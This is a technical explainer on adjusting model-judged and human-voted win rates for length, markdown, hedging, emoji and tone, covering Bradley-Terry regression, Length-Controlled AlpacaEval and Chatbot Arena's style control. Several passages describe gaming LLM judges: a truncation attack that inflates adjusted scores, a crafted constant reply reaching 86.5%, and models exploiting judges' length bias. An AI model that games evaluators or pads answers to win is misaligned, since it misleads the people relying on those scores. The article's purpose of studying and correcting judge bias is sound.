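# Adjusting model-judged win rates for formatting, hedging and tone

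## How presentation enters a win rate and what an adjustment estimates

Developers of large language models often need to know which of two models gives better answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for advice or explanations, that have no answer key. Paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use another language model as the judge. The judge receives a prompt and two answers and decides which answer is better. Its verdict depends on the content of the answers, but it can also depend on presentation features such as headings, bold text, lists, emoji, confident or hesitant wording, and a friendly tone. Evaluators can use statistical methods to estimate how much such a feature moves the verdicts and remove that amount from the result. Whether the adjusted result is better depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

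In a typical comparison, the evaluator sends one prompt to both models, puts the two answers into a template as A and B, and adds an instruction for the judge. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave the judge six criteria, among them accuracy and helpfulness, and told it not to let answer length, answer order or the assistants' names affect the verdict. The judge writes a short explanation and names a winner. Because some judges favour the answer in a particular position, evaluators randomise the order or ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time.

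The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, write it as

winrate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

where x is a prompt, z_m is the answer of the model under evaluation, z_b is the answer of a baseline model, and f is the judge's output: 1 if it prefers z_m, 0 if it prefers z_b, or a probability in between. E_x stands for the average over prompts. A model that competes against itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 58% into one of 42%. Nothing in the formula separates content from presentation. If bold text makes the judge more likely to prefer z_m, the win rate of m goes up, even if its answers contain nothing that the baseline's answers lack.

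### Why a model judge responds to presentation

Training data is probably part of the explanation. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, human annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such choices can learn that structure predicts approval. The researchers then built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery, vagueness). On average, the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's. When they fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the embellished answer lost, disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so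 training data at least influences these preferences. Extending this explanation to the chat models that usually serve as judges is an inference, because most developers of chat models do not publish their training data.

A judge may also misapply the criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that language models often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition, and that they mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Such a judge could give credit for a tidy layout when the evaluator had asked about accuracy. But some of a judge's response to presentation may be justified, since numbered steps are easier to follow than a long paragraph.

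How strongly presentation affects a verdict varies widely from judge to judge. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, assembled answers from known true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them. Among fifteen judges, several cheap ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, clearly favored the elaborated answers, while most of the strongest ranked the best answers correctly without any debiasing. Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the order of the answers hardly mattered any more and that the judges now marked padded answers down. But these judges reacted to an emotional tone at least as strongly as two judges from 2024. An evaluator therefore has to measure the effect of each presentation feature on the judge being used.

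### The Bradley–Terry model

A win rate against one baseline tells an evaluator little about a model that met other opponents. To put many models on one scale, evaluators fit a Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, although *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) traces it back at least to Zermelo in 1929. It gives each model a strength β and predicts

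P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B), where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that A beats B are the difference in their strengths, β_A − β_B. Equal strengths give log odds of 0, odds of 1 to 1 and a win rate of 50%.

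The fit is an ordinary logistic regression. Each comparison is a row, each model has a column, and the row holds +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. If the judge returns probabilities, an evaluator can fit the model to those, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) does after evening out the effect of answer order. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, centre the strengths on zero and report them in the style of Elo ratings, the points system familiar from chess:

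rating = 1000 + 400 · β / ln(10)

On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The conversion changes the units but not the order of the models or their predicted win rates.

A presentation feature enters the regression as one more term:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ · Δ)

Δ is the amount by which A's answer exceeds B's on the feature. Evaluators usually divide it by its standard deviation across all comparisons, so that γ is the change in log odds associated with a one-standard-deviation difference. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this extension to human votes in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, calling it "style control". The raw ranking uses the strengths from the plain model, and the adjusted ranking uses the strengths estimated together with the presentation terms.

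### A worked example

Suppose models A and B are equal in substance, so β_A − β_B = 0 once the regression includes bold text. In every comparison, A's answer has two standard deviations more bold text than B's. The evaluator has estimated a coefficient of 0.17 for bold text from a large collection of comparisons among many models. This size is realistic. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed human votes from a French public website where people compare chatbots, and found that one standard deviation more bold text went with 19.0% higher odds of winning, which corresponds to a coefficient of ln(1.19), or about 0.17.

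The log odds that A beats B are then 0 + 0.17 × 2 = 0.34. The odds are e^0.34, or about 1.4 wins for every loss, and the raw win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.34)), about 58%. On the Elo scale the gap is 400 × 0.34 / 2.303, about 59 points. A plain Bradley–Terry model has no term for bold text, so its estimate of A's strength includes the whole 0.34. To adjust for bold text, the evaluator sets Δ to zero and leaves the other terms unchanged, which gives log odds of 0 and an adjusted win rate of 50%.

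An adjustment can also reverse a ranking. Suppose B is now somewhat better in substance, with β_A − β_B = −0.20. The raw log odds are −0.20 + 0.34 = 0.14, so A wins about 53% of the comparisons. With bold text held equal, A wins about 45%.

The example takes the coefficient from outside because it can't be estimated from comparisons of A and B alone when the gap in bold text is constant. Equal strengths with a coefficient of 0.17 predict a win rate of 58%, and so do strengths 0.34 apart with a coefficient of zero. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, for a set of fixed answers that each have their own strength, any change in the coefficient can be offset by adjusting the strengths, leaving every predicted probability the same. In their tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how to divide the effect between the coefficient and the strengths.

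A leaderboard of models avoids this problem because the same model uses a lot of bold text in some answers and little in others. The evaluator can estimate γ by checking whether a model wins more often with its more heavily formatted answers. This estimate relies on the assumption that those answers are not also better in other ways.

### Confounder and mediator

Evaluators often call formatting and length confounders. Li and colleagues use the word for length, but note that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, count verbosity among the confounders in GPT-4's verdicts, and the abstract by Dubois and colleagues uses both "confounders" and "mediators" for much the same thing. Whether these features are confounders or mediators changes what the adjusted strength means, although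 the regression is calculated the same way.

A confounder is a common cause. When we study the effect of the model on the verdict, a confounder would have to influence both which model the judge sees and how the judge decides. A mediator is something that the choice of model changes and that in turn changes the verdict.

Epidemiologists face the same choice when they compare the health of immigrants with that of the surrounding population. *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets* (Nilsen, Klungsøyr and Stigum, 2023) gives the example of people from one country who smoke less than people from another. Smoking cannot have influenced where someone was born, so the causal path runs from country to smoking to health, and a regression that includes smoking removes part of what makes the two groups differ. A model's formatting habit is a mediator in the same way, because the evaluator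 picks the model and the model then writes the answer, including any bold text.

True confounding does occur in these datasets, and Katoch and colleagues describe a case. In the GPT-4-judged comparisons of MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, the model claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and the reverse was true of llama-13b. The researchers estimated that the judge favoured the second answer. The schedule of comparisons therefore determined both which models competed and which had the favoured position, so correcting for position removes an effect unrelated to either model. Randomising the order would have prevented this confounding, but it would not have changed how heavily a model formats its answers.

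Whether something counts as a confounder depends on the effect under study. In a study of how bold text itself affects a verdict, the care that went into an answer may well be a confounder, since careful answers could have both clearer structure and fewer mistakes.

### The total effect and the controlled direct effect

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the definitions that match the two rankings. The total effect compares outcomes when someone sets the cause to one value or another and lets everything downstream follow. Let Y be 1 if an answer beats an answer by model B to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise. The total effect of using A in place of B is

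E(Y_A) − E(Y_B)

In the example with equal substance this is 58% − 50%, or 8 percentage points, because B wins half of its comparisons against itself. The controlled direct effect also fixes the mediator, at a value z:

CDE_z = E(Y_{A,z} − Y_{B,z})

If z means "no difference in bold text", both terms are 50% and the effect is zero.

Pearl illustrates the difference with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also act on the disease. A researcher needs the total effect to learn how much the drug helps people who keep taking aspirin as they do now. The researcher needs the drug's effect at fixed levels of aspirin to advise patients on whether to take aspirin during the treatment.

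Whether to use the raw or the adjusted model ranking depends on its purpose. A company should use the raw ranking if it will show users each model's answers exactly as written and trusts the judge to react as those users would. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a company whose product strips out all markdown, or to a researcher who regards bold text as a nuisance feature, meaning one whose influence the evaluator has decided to remove. Neither ranking corrects an error in the other. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both side by side and warn against reading the adjusted strength as pure skill.

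Nilsen and colleagues name two conditions that must hold for a regression to yield a valid controlled direct effect. The first is no unmeasured confounding between exposure and outcome, which an evaluator can largely secure by giving every model the same prompts and randomising the order of the answers. The second is no unmeasured confounding between mediator and outcome, which is much harder to guarantee. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better. The coefficient for length then reflects some real quality, and the regression over-adjusts by removing that quality from the model's win rate.

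Nilsen and colleagues add that the regression must account for any interaction between exposure and mediator. If bold text helps one model's answers but not another's, the gap between the two models depends on the amount of bold text at which the evaluator compares them. A regression with a single γ for all models assumes that there is no such interaction.

### Three families of method

Regression on observed features adds terms for presentation to a model of the existing comparisons, then computes the result with those terms removed. Dubois and colleagues did this for length with a model judge, and Li and colleagues did it for length and markdown with human voters. The method needs no new comparisons, but it depends entirely on the assumption about the mediator (presentation) and the outcome (the verdict).

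Experiments with rewritten answers replace that assumption with an intervention. The evaluator produces a content-preserving rewrite, which changes only how much of one feature the answer has, and checks whether the verdict changes. Xu and colleagues show that comparing two versions of the same content, treated as equal in quality, makes it possible to estimate the coefficient, which ordinary comparisons of fixed answers could not determine. However, a language model asked to add bold text may alter other things too. *RATE* (2024) therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both versions have passed through the rewriting model, and the estimates differ markedly from those based on a single rewrite.

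Changes to the judge's input or instructions are meant to keep presentation from influencing the verdict, for example by converting both answers to the same format or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Soumik (2026) recommends either measure in *Judging the Judges*, and also found that requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict weakened the preference for markdown over plain prose with the same content. On a scale where 0 means no net preference and 1 means the judge always chooses markdown, the preference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of it remained.

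## Length-Controlled AlpacaEval as the model for later adjustments

Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, from 2024, is the best-known regression adjustment of a model-judged win rate. It corrects for answer length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline both answer every instruction, and a model judge compares the two answers. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge replies with a single token, and the software turns the probabilities of the possible replies into a preference between 0 and 1.

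AlpacaEval's developers did not adjust for length at first because people seemed to share the judge's preference for longer answers. According to the maintainers' notes on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, an earlier GPT-4 judge chose the longer answer 68% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters, and human annotators did so 64% of the time. When only one answer contained a list, the judge chose it 69% of the time and the annotators 61%. But after AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues write, models could exploit these preferences in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

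### The regression, term by term

Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's preference on instruction x with a logistic regression:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_{m,b} · tanh(Δ_len / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in strength between the evaluated model m and the baseline b, as in a Bradley–Terry model.

In the second term, Δ_len is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Applying tanh to Δ_len/s keeps the value between −1 and 1, so that extra length counts for less and less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 0.96. The coefficient φ_{m,b} converts this value into log odds. Each model has its own φ, so the regression allows length to help one model more than another, unlike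 ordinary style control, which uses a single coefficient for all models.

In the third term, γ_x measures how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly that difficulty affects the comparison with m. For instance, a baseline that is unusually good at coding will win more often on coding instructions, regardless of response length. Including difficulty reduces unexplained variation and makes the other estimates more precise, though the evaluator doesn't want to remove its effect.

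A joint regression on all the models on the leaderboard first estimates γ_x for each instruction. The software then holds those values fixed and fits θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, using that model's 805 comparisons. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' scores.

To adjust for length, the evaluator sets Δ_len to zero, which removes the second term, and averages the remaining predictions over the instructions:

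adjusted win rate(m, b) = 100 · E_x[ logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ) ]

The length-controlled win rate estimates the controlled direct effect at equal length. Suppose that on one instruction the strength term is −0.5, the instruction term is 0, the length coefficient φ is 0.8, and m's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the regression gives m a win probability of about 53%. Without the length term, the probability is 38%.

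### Why the term has to be antisymmetric

After an adjustment, two models' win rates against each other should still sum to 100%, and a model should still score 50% against itself. Dubois and colleagues point out that any added term preserves both properties if it is antisymmetric, meaning that it changes sign when the two answers are swapped.

To prove this, let g(z_m, z_b) be the added term, with g(z_m, z_b) = −g(z_b, z_m). If both answers are the same, g equals its own negative and must be 0. The other two terms are also 0 when a model is compared with itself, so the prediction is logistic(0), or 50%. If the models swap places, all three terms change sign, and because logistic(−t) = 1 − logistic(t), the prediction changes from p to 1 − p. The length term meets the condition on g because Δ_len changes sign when the answers swap and tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), provided φ is the same in both directions.

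A term that counted only the lists in m's answer would fail because it could favor one of two identical answers. With a coefficient of 0.2 per list, a model whose answer contained three lists would have log odds of 0.6, or a 65% chance of winning, against an identical answer.

### Adding lists or hedges

To control for other features, an evaluator adds one antisymmetric term for each:

log odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_len · tanh(Δ_len / s_len) + φ_list · tanh(Δ_list / s_list) + φ_hedge · tanh(Δ_hedge / s_hedge) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

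Δ_list could be the difference in the number of list items, and Δ_hedge the difference in hedges per hundred words. A rate is better than a count for hedges because a long answer has more room for them. The evaluator then sets only the terms for nuisance features to zero. Someone who objects to lists but thinks long answers deserve their wins would keep φ_len in the prediction, computed from the actual lengths.

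Dubois and colleagues describe this extension in one sentence, naming the presence of lists and a judge's preference for its own answers as biases that evaluators could represent as additional features, but they tested only length. According to the maintainers' notes on PyPI, the published scores also control only for length. The length term may still remove part of the effect of lists, because answers with lists tend to be longer and a regression without a list term can't separate the two. Li and colleagues soon applied the approach to human votes with style control, which they introduced on the blog of LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena. Their post gives AlpacaEval's tanh formula alongside their own way of normalising features.

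### Tests with verbosity prompts and human votes

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether a developer could still raise a model's score by asking it for longer answers. They ran models with their usual prompt, with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all necessary information, and with an instruction to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw → adjusted | Standard: raw → adjusted | Verbose: raw → adjusted |
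|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Across the models, the standard deviation over the three prompts fell from 25% to 10% of the score. An evaluator can test adjustments for other features the same way, for example by asking a model for more or fewer lists and measuring how much the adjusted score changes.

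A score that moves less isn't necessarily more accurate, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge GPT-4's answers under prompts of this kind. When GPT-4 was told to be concise, its win rate was 10.8% with human judges, 16.0% with the model judge and 35.2% after adjustment. When it was told to be detailed, relevant and logical, the figures were 66.7%, 70.2% and 49.4%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the adjusted rate has inherent problems, but these figures don't establish that, because people compared answers of different lengths and the adjusted rate is an estimate for equal lengths. Their second experiment is a fairer benchmark, because people compared the same answers with reference answers of similar length. The human win rates were then 29.6% for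 the concise answers and 58.9% for the detailed ones. The adjusted rate is still about 6 points too high for the first and 10 points too low for the second, so it seems to have removed some of what people valued in the fuller answers.

The other main test compared rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. Across the 38 models in both, the adjustment raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value was 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive. Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while several preference-tuned open models dropped 8. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

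The paper also tests two simpler corrections. One averages the win rate separately over instructions where the model's answer is longer and instructions where it is shorter. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. Both reduced the sensitivity to verbosity prompts to 15%, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96.

### The truncation attack

Developers can exploit an adjustment to raise a model's score. Dubois and colleagues took answers from GPT-4 and cut nearly all of them down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about equally long. The judge rejected the truncated answers, and the raw win rate was 3.7%. But because the model lost when its answers were very short and won when the lengths matched, the regression attributed the losses to length and corrected for them, which raised the win rate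 to 25.9%.

Regularisation addresses this by penalising large values of φ_{m,b}. The regression then attributes poor results first to the strength θ_m and uses length only to explain the remainder. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on models that were not manipulated, but the attack still more than tripled the raw score. Length-balancing, which averages over longer and shorter answers separately, did much worse, with a gain of 40.8 points from the attack.

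Controlling for other features would allow the same kind of gaming. If a leaderboard controlled for hedges, a developer could add them to answers that were likely to lose anyway, and the regression would attribute the losses to the hedges. Evaluators who add a term should probably penalise its coefficient too, and look at the raw score alongside the adjusted one.

### The positivity condition

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in an appendix to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the adjustment may rest on comparisons that never took place. Causal inference from observed data requires positivity, which here means that every model must produce some answers at the lengths the evaluator wants to compare, including some about as long as the baseline's. If a model's answers are always longer, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval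 doesn't check for this.

Suppose that all of a model's answers are between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The tanh value in the regression then stays between 0.96 and 1, so the length term is almost constant. Raising φ by 0.3 and lowering θ_m by 0.3 would hardly change the predictions for the judged answers, but it would lower an adjusted win rate of 50% to 43%. As with the constant gap in bold text, we can't tell from the verdicts which figure is right, and the result depends on the penalty and the shape of the tanh curve.

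D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected that positivity had failed in their own results. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers made its answers 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its adjusted win rate by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, its best gains were 2.5 and 5.1 points on two sets of questions. Another of their models gained more on MixEval-Hard, 7.7 and 6.0 points, but only 5.1 points in adjusted win rate. They didn't examine the lengths closely enough to confirm their suspicion.

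*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example, from Llama 3.1 8B models trained on answers that GPT-4o had rated. With GPT-4o as judge and an older GPT-4 as opponent, the full method had a raw win rate of 64.2% with answers averaging 5,324 characters, and a simplified variant had 66.8% with answers averaging 3,207. The length adjustment raised the first rate to 69.5% and lowered the second to 50.3%, so the model with longer answers went from slightly behind to 19 points ahead. The judge may really have disliked the longest answers, in which case the full method would do better at equal length. Tsai and colleagues warn that nobody has validated the regression for answers this long, and call for comparisons at matched length.

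An evaluator can start by plotting how much each model's answers differ in length from the baseline's and flagging any model with few differences near zero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking such a model for shorter or longer answers. This fills the gap with real comparisons, but asking for brevity may also change the content. Hu and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write baseline answers in five bands of 200 words each, then compared each model's answers with those in the same band. This needs no extrapolation, but it assumes that GPT-4 writes equally well at any prescribed length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) puts a word limit into the prompt and counts any longer answer as a loss. This makes users' wishes about length explicit, but the score then also measures compliance with the limit, which GPT-4 Turbo exceeded almost half the time.

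### Use in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval no longer serves as a leaderboard of leading models. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary entry, dates the last official leaderboard to 27 December 2024, before any of the frontier models of 2026. Research on training methods, where the models are usually small and open, still uses the adjusted win rate. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it as the primary metric, and *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports it next to the raw rate. Not all software supports the length adjustment; EvalScope's *alpaca eval* page, for example, offers the benchmark without it.

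Some researchers also interpret the gap between the adjusted and raw win rates. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares two training methods in 16 settings. In 14 of them, the adjusted rate exceeds the raw rate by more for the new method, which the paper presents as evidence of less length exploitation. The gap alone is weak evidence, because it depends on how the regression divides the effect between θ and φ. The new method also gave shorter answers in 12 of the 16 settings, which is easier to interpret.

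Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Tsai and colleagues changed both the judge and the opponents, so they note that the 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't carry over to their results. They also caution that the adjusted rate's small standard error, at most 0.26 points in their runs, measures only the fit of the regression. The raw rate's standard error, which reflects the choice of instructions, was as high as 1.9 points. They cite a 2025 attack by Zheng and colleagues that reached an adjusted win rate of 86.5% by giving the same specially crafted reply to every instruction. Controlling for length therefore offers little protection against other ways of fooling the judge.

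*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the regression to another task, translation, and finds that the adjusted and raw win rates agree within one or two points. The source text largely determines how long a translation can be, which probably leaves little length effect to remove.

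## Chatbot Arena's controls for markdown, emoji and sentiment

Chatbot Arena's judges are visitors to its website (later renamed LMArena, now Arena). According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the rankings. An evaluator with a model judge can run the same regression on the judge's verdicts, but Arena's coefficients don't apply to a model judge because they describe how Arena's visitors react to presentation.

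### The style-control regression

Li and colleagues write the regression for style control as

P(left answer wins) = logistic(Xβ + Zγ)

Xβ is the difference between the two models' strengths, as in a plain Bradley–Terry model. Z contains the differences in presentation features, and γ contains one coefficient for each feature. In the first version, from August 2024, the features are length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists.

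Each feature enters as a relative difference:

Z = normalise( (A − B) / (A + B) )

A and B are the amounts of the feature in the left and right answers. If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, the ratio is 20/1020, or 0.02. If they have 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens in both pairs, but readers will hardly notice it in the first. AlpacaEval's tanh formula gives both gaps the same value.

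The ratio is cruder for small counts. One list against none gives 1, as does ten against none, while three against two gives 0.2. If neither answer has a list, the ratio is 0/0 and the evaluator has to choose a value, most naturally 0. Li and colleagues don't specify the outer normalisation, so the conversions below assume the usual division by the standard deviation.

The software fits β and γ together by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p) over all votes, where p is the probability the regression assigned to the actual outcome. At the minimum, every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. The prediction errors are also uncorrelated with each presentation feature, so the regression no longer underestimates, for example, the longer answer's chance of winning.

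Arena fits the model strengths β and the style coefficients γ jointly, then ranks the models by β alone. In a joint fit, a larger γ for length can lower the strength of a model that writes at length and raise that of a terse one. Fitting β first and then using γ to explain the remaining errors would underestimate the effect of length, because the strengths would already include whatever a model usually gains from its long answers.

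### The coefficients from August 2024

The original post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the coefficients for three versions of the regression:

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In the first version, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 = 1.28). If the two models are equally strong, the longer answer wins about 56% of the time. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists raises the odds by 3%, and the same increase in headers or bold text raises them by about 2%. On the Elo scale, the length effect is 43 points and the list effect is 5. LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and the markdown effects "second order". On the French website, Zilinskas and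 colleagues found that bold text had a much larger effect.

When the regression leaves out length, the list coefficient rises from 0.031 to 0.111, or from 3% higher odds to 12%. The votes are the same in both versions. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, and a regression without a length term credits the lists with part of what length does. For an ordinary linear regression, the relation is exact:

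coefficient without length = coefficient with length + (length coefficient × extra length that goes with the feature)

It holds approximately for a logistic regression with small effects. For lists it gives 0.111 ≈ 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32. This suggests that an answer with one standard deviation more lists, and no difference in headers or bold text, is about a third of a standard deviation longer. Adding the markdown terms changes the length coefficient much less, from 0.267 to 0.249, because each term has little effect of its own.

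If a developer trains a model to write more lists and its answers become longer as a result, the list coefficient of 0.111 is the better guide to how the votes will change. If the developer only breaks existing paragraphs into bullet points, the length stays about the same and the coefficient of 0.031 is more relevant. Both uses assume that answers with more lists aren't also better in some other way.

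### How the rankings changed

Li and colleagues begin their post by asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. The table shows where some models ranked before and after the adjustment. "Hard prompts" is Arena's category for more demanding requests.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts: raw → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
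| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 → 7 |

The small models from OpenAI and xAI fell and both Claude models rose, as many users would have expected. This match with users' expectations is weak evidence that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, because users' impressions of the models prompted the analysis. The post's summary also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

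Changes in rank can make the adjustment look larger than it is, because a shift of a few points can move a model past several others of nearly the same strength. Five models, four of which are in the table, shared sixth place in the raw ranking. With both controls, they ranked fourth, sixth, ninth, eleventh and eighteenth. At the top, where the gaps were wider, chatgpt-4o-latest stayed first under every version of the regression.

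Rankings also depend on which features are controlled for. Gemini 1.5 Pro rises two places with a control for length, falls three with a control for markdown, and stays where it was with both. Claude 3 Opus rises eight places with the markdown control but only six with both. This is probably because omitting length inflates the markdown coefficients, which overcompensates models with plain formatting. An evaluator who wants to remove only the influence of markdown therefore still needs a length term in the regression.

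### Adding emoji and tone

By 2025, newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones. In April of that year, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. Software can count emoji, but tone has to be interpreted, so the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label it, while people still cast all the votes.

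The labelling model receives the whole conversation, with instructions to classify only the chatbot's replies. It should ignore the user's messages and disregard whether the subject itself is happy or sad. It then picks exactly one of five labels for the conversation:

- very positive: extremely enthusiastic, highly encouraging, very cheerful
- positive: friendly, supportive, slightly cheerful
- neutral: calm, factual, with minimal emotion
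- negative: slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated
- very negative: strongly dismissive, angry or sarcastic

Chen and colleagues don't report how often people would agree with these labels. Random labelling errors would probably make the tone coefficients too small, so the models' estimated strengths would still include part of the effect of tone. A single label also can't describe a conversation in which the chatbot's tone changes from cheerful to irritated.

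The researchers fitted the regression with all the features, and again with only emoji and tone:

| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
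| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length again has by far the largest coefficient. The emoji coefficient is close to zero, at 0.4% lower odds per standard deviation, although the researchers had suspected that emoji might matter as much as layout. But this coefficient compares answers with the same tone label. An answer with many smiling faces is likely to be labeled "very positive", in which case the tone terms capture the effect of the emoji. A regression with emoji and no tone could show how much the two overlap, but Chen and colleagues didn't publish one. They also don't report standard errors, so it is unclear whether the emoji coefficient differs from zero.

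With all the controls in place, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose noticeably. Chen and colleagues attribute these changes to the strong stylistic and emotional appeal of Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental. Tone may have contributed less than their explanation suggests, because the regression also controls for length, which has a coefficient eight times that of a very positive tone.

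### Why a 64% win rate goes with a coefficient of 0.0285

Chen and colleagues also computed how often an answer with one tone beats an answer with another. Each row gives the win rate, in percent, of the tone on the left:

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65 | 54 | 40 | 43 |
| Negative | 35 | – | 36 | 29 | 22 |
| Neutral | 46 | 64 | – | 41 | 36 |
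| Positive | 60 | 71 | 59 | – | 45 |
| Very positive | 57 | 78 | 64 | 55 | – |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 0.56. That is about 20 times the "very positive" coefficient of 0.0285.

Part of the gap comes from the units. Each coefficient is for a change of one standard deviation, but an answer either has a label or doesn't. The post doesn't give the share of answers with each label, so suppose that 10% are very positive, 50% are neutral, and the tones of two competing answers are independent. If a share p of answers has a label, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)), which is 0.42 for "very positive" and 0.71 for "neutral". When only one of the two answers has the label, they therefore differ by 2.4 standard deviations for "very positive" and 1.4 for "neutral".

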